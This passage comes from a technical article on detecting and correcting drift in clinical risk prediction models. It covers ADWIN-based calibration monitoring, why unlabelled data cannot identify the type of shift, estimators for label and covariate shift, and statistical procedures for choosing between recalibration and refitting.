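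For each new patient, the detector then calculates the gap between the predicted risk and the risk on the curve. If the model predicts 10% and the curve gives 8%, the error is 2 percentage points. The remaining task is to decide whether these errors have grown over time.

The detector does this with ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007. ADWIN keeps a variable-length window of recent values. *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing* explains that ADWIN adds each new value to the window and then tries every split into an older and a newer part, provided both are large enough. If the two parts differ too much, it drops the oldest data and checks again, until no split shows a large difference. To save memory and time, it groups the values into buckets and stores only each bucket's sum and variance.

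In the basic version of the algorithm, for values between 0 and 1, two parts differ too much if the difference between their averages exceeds

ε_cut = √[ln(4n/δ) ÷ (2m)], where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of values in the older and newer parts, n is their sum, and δ is the permitted false-alarm rate. The threshold falls as both parts grow. The n inside the logarithm raises the threshold slightly to account for the many possible splits. If the true average hasn't changed, the probability of a cut at any given step is at most δ. If the true averages of the two parts differ by more than 2ε_cut, then with probability at least 1 − δ, ADWIN shortens the window to the newer part or less. Davis and colleagues made the test one-sided, so it reacts when the errors grow but not when calibration improves.

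ADWIN can be used without estimating the size, speed or date of the change, but it needs more data as a result. Suppose the hospital applied it directly to deaths, with δ = 0.05 and equal numbers of patients before and after the fall from 5% to 4%. The difference of one percentage point would exceed the basic threshold only after about 340,000 outcomes. A version that accounts for the low variance of rare outcomes would need about 58,000. Half of those would have to come from after the fall, which would take nearly five years at 500 patients a month.

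Davis and colleagues feed calibration errors into the drift detector ADWIN. These errors fluctuate much less than individual deaths, which should make real changes easier to detect. But ADWIN's guarantees assume that successive values are independent, and these are not, because the calibration curve used to compute them barely changes from one patient to the next. The detector's false-alarm rate is therefore not mathematically guaranteed and has to be tested empirically.

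Davis and colleagues report that the detector accurately found calibration drift in simulations and case studies. After an alarm, the data in ADWIN's window can also be used to update the model. In the simulations, these windows consisted mostly of data from after the drift began, as they should. Simulations are the best place to measure delays and false alarms, because nobody knows exactly when real patients or treatments began to change.

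In the VA surgical study, the detector's alarms led to between two and six recalibrations per model over ten years. Davis and colleagues trained three random forests on operations from 2013 and monitored them from 2014. After each alarm, a separate procedure determined whether and how to recalibrate the model. The mortality model was recalibrated twice, in 2014 and 2018, and the pneumonia model four times. The readmission model was recalibrated six times, twice in 2014, once each in 2017 and 2018, and twice in 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted outcome rates. The share of patients readmitted also fell the most, from 9.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023, which may explain why this model needed the most recalibrations. There may have been more alarms than recalibrations, since the procedure could leave a model unchanged.

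All three models needed recalibration in 2014, the first year after training. In the 2013 test data, the pneumonia model already had an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.92, with a confidence interval of 0.86 to 0.99. The mortality model's ratio was also 0.92, though its interval included 1. Some of the early alarms may therefore have been due to miscalibration present from the start rather than drift.

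### Changes that affect decisions

With enough data, even a trivial change becomes statistically significant. With a year of VA operations, the test at the start of this section can detect a fall in risk from 5% to about 4.85%, which would change almost no decisions. But at a small hospital, a harmful change can stay statistically insignificant for months. A team can use significance to judge how confident to be that something changed, but it also needs to decide how large a change would matter.

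Some teams set a limit on the size of the error. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for Covid-19 patients in New York City that checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, moved forward 500 patients at a time and triggered an update when miscalibration passed a threshold. A fixed limit doesn't become oversensitive as data accumulate, but the window has to be large enough. Among 2,000 patients with a 5% risk, chance alone can move the observed-to-expected ratio to between about 0.81 and 1.19, so a 10% limit would produce frequent false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test addresses both oversensitivity and chance variation because it signals only when there is strong evidence that performance has deteriorated by more than a chosen tolerance.

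The overall ratio is also a poor guide to individual decisions. Davis and colleagues warn that it can conceal drift in the range of risk that matters clinically. Suppose doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, and 1,000 patients fall into two groups:

| Predicted risk | Patients | Expected deaths | Actual deaths | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 800 | 32 | 40 | 1.25 |
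| 12% | 200 | 24 | 16 | 0.67 |
| All | 1,000 | 56 | 56 | 1.00 |

The overall ratio is perfect, yet the 200 patients above the threshold have an actual risk of 8%, so doctors treat all of them unnecessarily. The calibration slope, about 0.42, would reveal the problem. The errors tracked by the calibration-curve detector would too, because the detector measures each patient's gap separately, so overestimates don't offset underestimates. The average gap here is 1.6 percentage points. But the same average could come from a model that predicts 41.6% for patients at 40% risk, which wouldn't change their treatment.

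A hospital that cares mainly about the decision could run a separate test on patients near the threshold. Detecting a fall from 12% to 8% takes about 470 patients from that group, which requires roughly 2,300 patients overall. Here this is quicker than detecting a one-point change in the whole population, because the error within the group is larger.

Smaller groups are harder to monitor. Women made up about 9% of the VA's surgical patients, so a test on women alone takes about eleven times as long to collect the same number of outcomes as a test on all patients. Davis and colleagues found that gaps in model performance between groups defined by race or sex changed over the ten years. Their detector followed current practice and tracked only the whole population, so it could not flag those gaps specifically.

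### From alarm to explanation

An alarm shows that performance has fallen but not why. The calibration errors may have grown because surgery became safer, because the hospital extended the model to new patients or because the model stopped receiving a blood test result. Doctors may also have acted on the predictions and prevented some of the predicted deaths. The start of ADWIN's window gives a rough date for the change, though the date is vague if the change was gradual. Staff can compare this date with software updates, new treatment guidelines and other known events.

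Recalibrating a model after an alarm, without first finding the cause, can make its predictions worse. Suppose a fault delays the results of an important blood test, and the model treats missing results as normal. Very ill patients now look healthier than they are, more patients die than predicted, and the detector correctly raises an alarm. Recalibrating raises the predicted risk of every patient, including those whose results arrived on time. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths looks right again, but the model still underestimates the risk of very ill patients whose results are missing. When a technician repairs the fault, the model starts to overestimate risk overall, and the hospital can't detect this until it has recorded enough new outcomes.

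## What can be known before outcomes arrive?

A hospital that predicts death within 30 days waits a month for each outcome, but it has the model's inputs on the day of the prediction. A monitor that needed only those inputs could react a month sooner. However, the same change in inputs can accompany very different changes in risk.

Suppose a model uses a single input, a marker that patients either carry or don't. In the training data, half the patients carry it. The risk is 80% for carriers and 20% for everyone else, and the model has learned both numbers exactly. In use, 68% of patients carry the marker, and nobody knows any outcomes yet. At least three explanations fit:

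- **Covariate shift:** More carriers are arriving, but a carrier's risk is still 80% and a non-carrier's is still 20%.
- **Label shift:** The outcome has become more common. As before, 80% of patients with the outcome carry the marker, and so do 20% of those without it. The overall outcome rate must then be 80%, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. By Bayes' rule, the risk is 0.64 ÷ 0.68 = 94% for carriers and 0.16 ÷ 0.32 = 50% for the others.
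- **Concept shift:** More carriers are arriving, and a new treatment has cut their risk to 50%.

| Explanation | Risk with marker | Risk without | Overall outcome rate | Observed-to-expected ratio | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 80% | 20% | 61% | 1.00 | Leave the model alone |
| Label shift | 94% | 50% | 80% | 1.32 | Raise everyone's risk |
| Concept shift | 50% | 20% | 40% | 0.66 | Lower the risk of carriers only |

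The unlabelled data are identical in all three cases, so adding a million more patients would only make the 68% estimate more precise. If the team guessed wrong and corrected for label shift when the treatment was the real cause, the model would give a risk of 94% to patients whose actual risk is 50%.

*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that the type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data. Its proposed method does not need the type to be identified, but it does need two unlabelled groups of new cases, with the outcome more common in one group than in the other.

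### When accuracy is identifiable

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general version of this point. If an analyst knows the old joint distribution P(X, Y) and the new input distribution P(X) exactly, these facts and any assumptions about the shift uniquely determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if they uniquely determine P(Y|X) on that data. Someone who knows P(Y|X) could also build the best possible predictor, so finding a model's accuracy on the new data is, in general, as hard as finding the best model.

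One direction of the proof is immediate because anyone who knows P(X) and P(Y|X) can calculate the accuracy of any classifier. For the other direction, suppose two versions of P(Y|X) are both consistent with what is known. A classifier that predicts "no outcome" wherever the first version gives the higher risk, and "outcome" wherever it gives the lower one, makes more errors under the first version than under the second. In the marker example, label shift gives every patient a higher risk than covariate shift does, so this classifier predicts "no outcome" for everyone. It is wrong for 80% of patients under label shift and 61% under covariate shift. An estimator receives the same data in both situations, so it must return the same number, which is wrong in at least one of them. Therefore, no estimator works for every kind of shift.

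The proof uses a classifier chosen for the purpose, so it doesn't show whether accuracy can be known for a particular classifier. In the example, the natural classifier predicts the outcome for carriers and no outcome for everyone else. It is right for 80% of patients under covariate shift, and also under label shift, where it is right for 94% of carriers and 50% of the others. A team that knew one of these two shifts had happened, but not which, would therefore know this classifier's accuracy, though not the model's calibration. If the team also couldn't rule out the concept shift, under which accuracy is 60%, it wouldn't know the accuracy either. And if it couldn't rule out any shift, choosing a particular classifier wouldn't help, because the new outcomes might match all of its predictions or none of them.

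Garg and colleagues make a sign error in an example with two bell-shaped input distributions, which leads them to state that covariate shift and label shift produce different error rates for every classifier. A classifier that predicts the outcome for everyone does better under one of the shifts, and a classifier that predicts it for nobody does better under the other, so a cut-off between these extremes has the same error rate under both. The mistake doesn't affect their main result, which needs only one classifier whose error rates differ between the shifts.

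In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a counterpart for models that return a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. They require the set to contain the true label at a minimum rate within every class, such as 90% of the cases in that class. A model can always meet this requirement by returning every label, so their result concerns how small the sets can be. They construct two new distributions that are both consistent with the same old data and the same new inputs. Any rule that meets the requirement under both, without using new outcomes, returns larger sets than necessary under one of them.

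The marker example has the same problem. To include "outcome" in the set for 90% of the patients who will have it, a hospital has to include it for all carriers and some non-carriers. Under covariate shift, 5% of the non-carriers is enough, but under label shift the hospital needs 50%. A hospital that doesn't know which shift happened has to include it for 50%. If it was covariate shift, about 14 in every 100 patients get "outcome" in their set unnecessarily.

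The result doesn't rule out guarantees under a specific assumption such as label shift, and methods that use no new outcomes sometimes do well in practice. Han and colleagues tested a common method that sets a separate threshold for each class using the old data. When one image classifier moved from clip art to photographs, a single shared threshold covered 98% of images overall but only 19% of the worst class. Separate thresholds raised that 19% to 86%. When another classifier moved from sketches to photographs, separate thresholds reduced average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes from 87% to 78%, and the prediction sets became almost three times as large. The old thresholds alone gave no way to predict whether coverage in the weakest classes would rise or fall.

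They propose collecting outcomes for a sample of new cases. With 60 classes, a 90% target and 95% confidence, every class needs at least 74 labelled cases before all the thresholds become usable. With two classes, the same formula gives 42 cases per class. If 5% of patients die, a hospital has to follow about 840 patients to record 42 deaths.

Distinguishing the three explanations of the marker example takes far fewer outcomes. The sample-size formula for a change in the death rate gives about 16 carriers to distinguish a risk of 80% from 50%, and about 16 non-carriers to distinguish 20% from 50%. Most real shifts are smaller, so detecting them requires more outcomes.

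### Three estimators and their assumptions

Estimators that work without new outcomes have to replace the missing information with an assumption. Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. It reuses old cases, whose outcomes are known, and gives more weight to those that have become more common:

estimated error rate = average over old cases of w(x) × error, where w(x) = new P(x) ÷ old P(x)

The error is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. In the marker example, carriers get a weight of 0.68 ÷ 0.50 = 1.36 and non-carriers get 0.32 ÷ 0.50 = 0.64. The weighted old data contain 68% carriers, like the new data, and 61% of the weighted patients have the outcome. An analyst can use the weighted data to estimate the error rate or any other measure, including the observed-to-expected ratio and the calibration slope.

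Analysts can't tell from the estimate whether the assumption is false. After the new treatment, importance weighting would still put the observed-to-expected ratio at 1, when the actual ratio is 0.66. The method also needs overlap, since it can't weight a kind of patient that is absent from the old data. With many inputs, analysts usually estimate the weights by training a second classifier to distinguish old cases from new ones. A few cases can get enormous weights and dominate the average, so analysts often cap the weights.

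Under label shift, the unknown quantity is the new outcome rate. Lipton and colleagues estimate it from the model's predictions by inverting a confusion matrix. Each entry of the matrix C is the share of old cases with a particular combination of predicted and true label. Let μ be the shares of new cases that receive each predicted label, and let w be the unknown factors by which each true label has become more or less common. If the profiles P(X|Y) haven't changed, then

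C w = μ, and therefore w = C⁻¹ μ

With two labels this reduces to

new outcome rate = (share now flagged − old false-positive rate) ÷ (old true-positive rate − old false-positive rate)

In the marker example, the classifier flags the carriers. It used to flag 80% of patients with the outcome and 20% of those without it. It now flags 68% of all patients, so the new outcome rate is (0.68 − 0.20) ÷ (0.80 − 0.20) = 80%. The factors in w are 1.6 for patients with the outcome and 0.4 for the others. Weighting the old cases by these factors gives an estimate of any performance measure under label shift.

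The method works even if the predictions are biased or uncalibrated, because the confusion matrix records how often the model makes each kind of error. But the predictions must carry some information about the outcome, or the matrix has no inverse. A weak model also amplifies noise. In this example, an error of one percentage point in the share flagged changes the estimated outcome rate by 1.7 points. If the true-positive rate were only 30%, with the same false-positive rate of 20%, the change would be 10 points. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares this method with a maximum-likelihood alternative, which treats the predicted probabilities as correct and so depends more on calibration.

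Unlabelled data can sometimes refute label shift. If 90% of the new patients carried the marker, the formula would give an outcome rate of 117%, so something else must have changed. However, a rate between 0% and 100% doesn't confirm label shift. In the other two cases in the table, the method would still return 80%, although the true outcome rates are 61% and 40%.

Garg and colleagues' own estimator, average thresholded confidence, relies on the model's confidence, such as the probability it gives to the label it predicts. It has two steps:

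1. On old cases with known outcomes, find the threshold t at which the share of predictions with confidence below t equals the error rate.
2. On new cases, estimate the error rate as the share of predictions with confidence below t.

Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of old cases, and 10% of its predictions on those cases have a confidence below 0.7. If 18% of its new predictions are below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 18%. The method doesn't have to identify which predictions are wrong. The estimate is exact when there are as many wrong predictions above the threshold as right ones below it. Setting the threshold so that the share of old predictions below it equals the old error rate guarantees this balance on the old data, and the method assumes the shift preserves it.

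The estimates were usually two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on standard image and text datasets. On naturally shifted versions of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best variant's estimate of accuracy was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 points for averaging the model's confidence. It did much worse when the new data contained kinds of object that were absent in training. In a test with 26 categories of non-living things, the error was 10 points for kinds of object seen in training and 18 points for new kinds, on which other methods did even worse.

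These results may not carry over to hospital records. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explanation Shift* that a dog looks like a dog in any collection of photographs, whereas in tables of data the relation between inputs and outcome can change, as buying behaviour did during the pandemic. In the marker example, the model's confidence is 80% for every patient before and after the shift, so a method based on confidence cannot detect the shift, even if the treatment has reduced accuracy to 60%. Accuracy is also the wrong quantity to estimate for rare outcomes. If the death rate doubles from 5% to 10% after a model is built, the model can still be 90% accurate by predicting survival for everyone.

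More recent estimators use different assumptions. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed when the distribution can change arbitrarily, and analyses shifts in which the outcome and only a few inputs change together. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds predictions from a large general-purpose model, because a model's own outputs become more biased under shift. It combines the two models' predictions into substitute labels and measures how often the monitored model agrees with them. This helps if the general-purpose model is right where the monitored one is wrong, but it doesn't detect mistakes that both models make. Zhang and colleagues guarded against such shared mistakes by keeping a few true labels.

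### Alarms based on inputs

Many monitoring tools compare recent inputs with a reference sample, without estimating performance, and raise an alarm if the two differ by more than chance would explain. A test on the marker would usually detect the rise from 50% to 68% after about 60 patients, which a hospital with 500 patients a month would see in less than four days. But the alarm would be the same under all three explanations, including the one in which the model is still perfectly calibrated. These tools can also fail to raise an alarm when the model has become miscalibrated. If the new treatment arrives while the share of carriers remains 50%, a test of the inputs can't detect the change, however many patients it covers.

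*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, notes that most research concentrates on detecting shifts without assessing their effect on performance. A recent example is *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), in which Almansour and Tonguz compared open-source detection tools. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial images and applied them to another, where the accuracy of one network fell from 98% to 84%. Most tests detected the shift more often as the number of images per test grew from 16 to 64, though the rate varied a lot between tests and classifiers. Every shift in the study reduced accuracy, so the detection rates don't show how often the tools would flag a harmless shift.

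One way to ignore some harmless changes is to monitor how the model uses its inputs. Mougan and colleagues do this with Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the inputs. The contributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction. For a linear model with independent inputs, the contribution of input j is

a_j × (x_j − average of x_j)

where a_j is the input's coefficient. Mougan and colleagues calculate these contributions for old and new cases, then train a second classifier to tell the two groups apart. If its AUROC is about 0.5, the model is using its inputs as before. A higher value triggers the alarm, and the classifier's coefficients indicate which inputs are responsible.

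An input that the model ignores has a coefficient of 0, so it contributes nothing to the prediction and a change in it doesn't trigger an alarm. The method can also detect changes that tests of one input at a time miss. In one simulation, the outcome depended on the product of two inputs, and the correlation between them rose from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 cases from each period, separate tests of the inputs detected no change, while tests of their contributions found very strong evidence of one. A test of both inputs together could also have detected it. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, recommends running such checks before predictions reach users.

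The contributions still depend only on the model and the inputs, so in the marker example they change in the same way under all three explanations. Mougan and colleagues accept that their method doesn't overcome the impossibility results and present it as a source of hints for engineers.

Other monitors measure disagreement between models. Several models can fit the old data equally well and still give different answers for unfamiliar cases, so growing disagreement suggests that the old data are a poor guide to the new cases. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) develops a monitor of this kind, designed to ignore harmless shifts, and proves that it detects harmful ones under certain assumptions about how the distribution changes. Some assumption is unavoidable because if the new treatment changes the risk but not the inputs, the models disagree no more than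 before.

*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (Darabi, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error directly in a study of mobile networks. A base station has to estimate how distance, obstacles and movement distort a phone's signal, so the phone sends pilots, which are symbols the base station already knows. The study simulated a neural network that estimates the distortion from these pilots. It compared three monitors, each set to raise a false alarm in 5% of time windows on a familiar type of radio channel.

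One monitor tracked activation drift, a change in the network's internal signals. It flagged 59% of the windows from a channel type absent from training, even though the network's error was practically the same there as on the familiar type. Another monitor, which tracked input drift, flagged 43% of the windows from a different harmless type but only 13% of those from a type on which the network's estimates were far worse.

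The third monitor measured the error itself. It hid some of the pilots from the network, compared the network's estimates with the hidden measurements and subtracted the expected noise. The table gives the share of windows with an alarm across all conditions. A window counts as harmful if its error was at least 1.5 times the error on the familiar channel, and as harmless if it was at most 1.2 times.

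| Monitor | Harmful windows | Harmless windows | Harmless, averaged over five windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on hidden pilots | 82% | 9% | 8% |
| Activation drift | 58% | 34% | 60% |
| Input drift | 38% | 31% | 53% |

Averaging over five windows made the drift monitors worse on harmless shifts, because the extra data strengthened the evidence that the signals had changed, even though the change did not affect performance. Averaging also raised the share of harmful windows detected by the monitor of hidden pilots to 96%.

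A hidden pilot is a noisy measurement of what the network predicts, although Darabi and colleagues call this monitor label-free. A hospital could check a model that predicts blood test results in a similar way, but not one that predicts death within 30 days, because it has no early measurement of that outcome. Even in the simulations, the monitored error was an imperfect guide to what users care about. When the base station used this error to choose between the network and a conventional method, its estimates of the distortion improved on average, but the base station failed to decode 33% to 39% of data blocks, compared with 16% to 17% using the conventional method alone. The comparison of alarms comes from a single training run of a small network, so the exact percentages would probably differ elsewhere.

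### Separating faulty inputs from a changed population

The delayed blood test, which made very ill patients look healthier than they were, is another kind of shift that we can't interpret from input alarms. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service won't renew their subscriptions. Recorded listening may fall because customers are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a failed database lookup fills in zeros for customers who are as active as ever.

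Leest and colleagues simulated both situations and estimated the model's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged customers who leave with the share of leavers the model flags. They compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which matches each new case to an old one and assumes the recorded inputs have changed but the outcomes have not. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

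| What really changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the activity records became zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator did well when its assumption was true, but when the assumption was false it did worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

Their own method, counterfactual model testing, takes the missing information from the records of the data pipeline:

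1. Check these records for faults, such as failed lookups or outdated values, and measure how often each one now occurs.
2. Introduce the same faults at the same rates into old cases with known outcomes.
3. Weight the old cases to match the current population, using only inputs that the faults haven't affected.
4. Run the model on the altered cases and calculate its performance from their outcomes.

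Engineers can repeat the test with one fault left out to estimate how much a repair would help.

The method assumes that engineers have identified the faults and can reproduce them. It also assumes that among people with the same unaffected inputs, the true values of the other inputs and the outcomes follow the same distribution as before. This is a form of the covariate shift assumption, so the method still can't detect a new treatment that lowers the risk of otherwise identical patients.

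When these conditions held approximately, the estimates improved. With missing inputs in the subscription model, the estimated F1 score was off by 11.2 points (out of 100) when the researchers assumed no change, 9.9 with importance weighting and 6.8 with the full method. Across twelve public datasets, the corresponding errors were 4.8, 4.0 and 2.6. There were exceptions, such as a model of loan defaults, for which assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of the F1 score than the full method (an error of 2.9 points against 3.4). Leest and colleagues introduced all the faults themselves, and in the main experiments they gave the method complete information about them. In a separate test with four simultaneous faults, the errors grew when some of the faults were not identified.

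A hospital could apply this to its delayed blood tests. Its records show which results arrived late, so staff could remove results from old patients' data at the same rate and see how calibration changes, without waiting to see which new patients die. They would have to match which kinds of patients had late results, as well as how many results were late. If results are late mainly for very ill patients, removing results at random, as Leest and colleagues did in their experiments, would probably understate the harm to calibration.

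In a twelve-week illustration with the subscription model, the tests helped show which fault to repair. In week 6, the lookup of customer profiles failed for a substantial share of customers, but repairing it would have helped little. The tests correctly identified a more important fault, a changed code for payment methods. In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in the model's performance that would have happened even without the artificial faults. The share of customers who left nearly doubled at the same time, but Leest and colleagues could not establish the cause of the fall. Outcomes took 37 days to arrive, so a team that relied on the estimate would have learned of the problem more than a month late.

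## Which update suits which shift, and how is it chosen?

Once outcomes have arrived, a team can correct a model without knowing why it went wrong, but the team has to decide how much of the model to change. Too small a correction leaves errors in place, while one that is too large fits chance features of the update set and can make predictions worse for the next patients. *Methods for updating a risk prediction model for cardiac surgery* (Siregar, Nieboer and colleagues, 2019) describes three updates of increasing size: intercept recalibration, logistic recalibration and model revision, which refits the model with the same inputs. It also covers Bayesian updating, which blends the old coefficients with new data, and a statistical test for choosing an update.

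### Three sizes of update

Let p be the original predicted risk and p′ the corrected one, and let logit(p) stand for the log-odds of p. The model has k coefficients for its inputs x₁ to x_k. The three updates are:

- **Intercept recalibration:** logit(p′) = a + logit(p)
- **Logistic recalibration:** logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)
- **Model revision (refitting):** logit(p′) = a + β₁x₁ + … + β_k x_k

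The first two keep the old model and correct its output. Logistic recalibration takes its correction from the same regression that measures the calibration slope. Refitting keeps only the list of inputs and re-estimates all the coefficients.

| Update | Parameters | Data it needs | Change it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept recalibration | 1 | Few outcomes | Everyone's odds change by the same factor |
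| Logistic recalibration | 2 | Somewhat more, from patients with a wide range of predicted risks | All the inputs' effects become weaker or stronger by the same factor |
| Refitting | k + 1 | Many outcomes, and more for each extra input | The effects of individual inputs change |

At a hospital with 500 patients a month and a 5% death rate, four months of data contain about 100 deaths. That is enough to estimate an intercept correction, expressed as a multiplier on the odds, to within about 20%. To decide whether there is enough data for refitting, statisticians often count the outcomes per coefficient. At 20 deaths per coefficient, a model with 12 coefficients would need 240 deaths, or almost ten months of data.

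Intercept recalibration is the exact remedy for label shift. If π is the overall outcome rate, Bayes' rule in logarithms gives

logit P(Y = 1 | x) = ln[P(x | Y = 1) ÷ P(x | Y = 0)] + logit(π)

Label shift changes π but not the typical profiles P(x | Y), so the first term on the right stays the same for every patient, and everyone's log-odds move by the same constant, logit(new π) − logit(old π). In the label-shift version of the marker example, the outcome rate rose from 50% to 80%, so the constant is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) − ln(0.5 ÷ 0.5) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Adding it raises a carrier's log-odds from ln 4 to ln 16, a risk of 94%, and a non-carrier's from −ln 4 to 0, a risk of 50%.

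Intercept recalibration can do harm if the shift has another form. Suppose a treatment has halved the odds of the outcome for some patients and left them unchanged for the others. Recalibration corrects the total number of predicted outcomes by lowering everyone's predicted risk, so the predictions that were already correct become too low. In the treatment version of the marker example, it would lower the non-carriers' predicted risk from a correct 20% to 7%.

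Logistic recalibration can correct errors that cancel out in the total. Intercept recalibration would change nothing for the earlier model that predicted the right number of deaths but gave 4% to patients at 5% risk and 12% to patients at 8%. Logistic recalibration gives

logit(p′) = −1.60 + 0.42 × logit(p)

which turns 4% into 5% and 12% into 8%. Doctors who treat everyone above 10% would then no longer treat the patients at 8% unnecessarily.

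Neither kind of recalibration can correct for a change in the effect of one input. Suppose smoking and diabetes each raise a patient's predicted risk to 10%, and a new drug then removes the danger of diabetes. The smoker and the diabetic now have different risks, but any correction calculated from the old prediction p alone gives them the same new prediction. Separating their predictions requires changing the diabetes coefficient.

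A team can make such a change without refitting the whole model. *A review of statistical updating methods for clinical prediction models* (Su, Jaki and colleagues) describes intermediate updates, in which the analyst first recalibrates and then adjusts only some coefficients or adds new inputs. Some researchers pick the coefficients with statistical tests and others use expert knowledge. Adjusting only some coefficients would suit heart surgery, where Hickey and colleagues found that only some risk factors' effects had shrunk.

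### Why recalibration cannot restore discrimination

Take two patients, where the model gives the first a higher risk than the second. If b is positive, then

logit(p₁) > logit(p₂) implies a + b × logit(p₁) > a + b × logit(p₂)

The first patient still has the higher risk after recalibration, and the same is true of every other pair, so the AUROC stays exactly the same. (A negative b would reverse the ranking, but it would mean that the model's high-risk patients were doing better than its low-risk ones, and nobody should recalibrate such a model.)

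For example, the AUROC of the scan-based system that Kopanitsa followed fell by 0.07 to 0.79 in routine use. Recalibration could have corrected the system's intercept and slope but would not have changed its AUROC. Improving the ranking would have required new coefficients, additional inputs or repairs to the existing inputs.

*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* notes that intercept recalibration is simple to report and may confuse users less because it keeps patients in the same order of risk. Doctors who have learned which patients the model ranks as highest risk can still rely on that order after the update, although a patient's predicted risk may cross a treatment threshold.

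If several old models are available, a team can change the ranking with few new parameters. Su and colleagues call one method stacked regression. With two models, it is

logit(p′) = π₀ + π₁ × logit(p₁) + π₂ × logit(p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are now the two models' predictions for the same patient, and the π's are weights estimated on the update set. If the models rank patients differently, the combination can rank them better than either model alone. But models of the same outcome usually make similar predictions, which makes their separate weights hard to estimate. Su and colleagues compared simple updating, combined models and continuous updating on British heart surgery data and found no strategy good enough to use to the exclusion of the others.

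### The danger of refitting too soon

Refitting is often not the safest choice, even though it can make every correction that recalibration can. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017) show why in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method for updating*. One of their examples is a model that predicts whether a man's prostate cancer is indolent rather than clinically important. Its developers used data from 409 hospital patients, 20% of whom had indolent cancer. Vergouwe and colleagues applied it to 278 men in Rotterdam whose cancer was found by screening. Of these men, 49% had indolent cancer.

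The model's calibration intercept in Rotterdam was 2.58 and its slope was 1.01, so the predicted odds were all about 13 times too low but the spread of the predictions was right. Pure label shift would have produced an intercept of only 1.37, because the overall odds of indolent cancer had grown by a factor of 3.9. The screened men must also have looked less likely to have indolent cancer on the model's inputs. Intercept recalibration still corrected the overall error, because it works when the log-odds are all off by the same amount, whatever the cause.

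Refitting made the predictions worse. The coefficient for one biopsy tissue grade went from −0.30 to +0.37, and that for a second grade went from −0.05 to −1.74. Vergouwe and colleagues used resampling to estimate how the refitted model would perform on new patients. Its AUROC was 0.75, the same as before, but its calibration slope was 0.86, so its predictions would be too extreme. If the model had been refitted on only the first 100 men, the slope would have been 0.76.

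Siregar and colleagues had much more data when they updated EuroSCORE II for a national group of Dutch heart surgery patients. Logistic recalibration significantly improved its performance without a risk of overfitting, and they conclude that larger samples allow more extensive updates. A single hospital using the same type of update would have far fewer deaths from which to estimate it.

### The closed test

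The usual advice is to match the update to the size of the change. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, recommends simple updating for minimal differences and partial or full revision for more substantial ones. *Learning from drops*, a review of AI in cancer blood tests, adds that the choice should also depend on the type of deterioration and the amount of data. This advice is sensible, but the analyst must still decide when a difference is substantial and when there is enough data.

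Vergouwe and colleagues turned the advice into a fixed procedure based on the likelihood ratio statistic, which is twice the difference between two models' log-likelihoods. A model's log-likelihood is the sum, over all patients, of the logarithm of the probability it gave to the patient's actual outcome. The refitted model always fits the update set at least as well as the others, because it estimates more parameters from that set. If the extra parameters are useless, the statistic is on average about equal to their number, so only a much larger value is evidence that they are needed.

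For a model with k coefficients, the closed test has three steps, usually at the 5% level:

1. Compare the refitted model with the original, using k + 1 degrees of freedom (the number of extra parameters). If the difference isn't significant, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with intercept recalibration, using k degrees of freedom. If the difference isn't significant, change only the intercept.
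3. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with logistic recalibration, using k − 1 degrees of freedom. If the difference isn't significant, use logistic recalibration. If it is, refit.

In the prostate example, the first statistic was 326 with 8 degrees of freedom, so the model clearly needed an update. The second was 7.3 with 7 degrees of freedom, very close to the average of 7 expected if the extra parameters added nothing. The procedure therefore stopped and selected intercept recalibration.

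The order of the steps limits false alarms. Testing each update separately against the original would give three chances to find a spurious difference. In the closed test, a correct model gets an update only if the first comparison is significant, which should happen 5% of the time. In simulations, the rate was 7% to 8% with five outcomes per coefficient and 5% to 6% with twenty.

This protection makes simple changes harder to detect. Suppose the hospital's model has 12 coefficients and the only change is that the death rate has fallen from 5% to 4%. The first statistic has 13 degrees of freedom and must exceed 22.4, compared with 3.8 in a direct test of the intercept. The hospital would need about 8,000 patients for an 80% chance of getting past the first step, but about 3,500 for the same chance with the direct test. If its staff have good reason to think only the death rate has changed,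 they can save nine months by testing the intercept alone.

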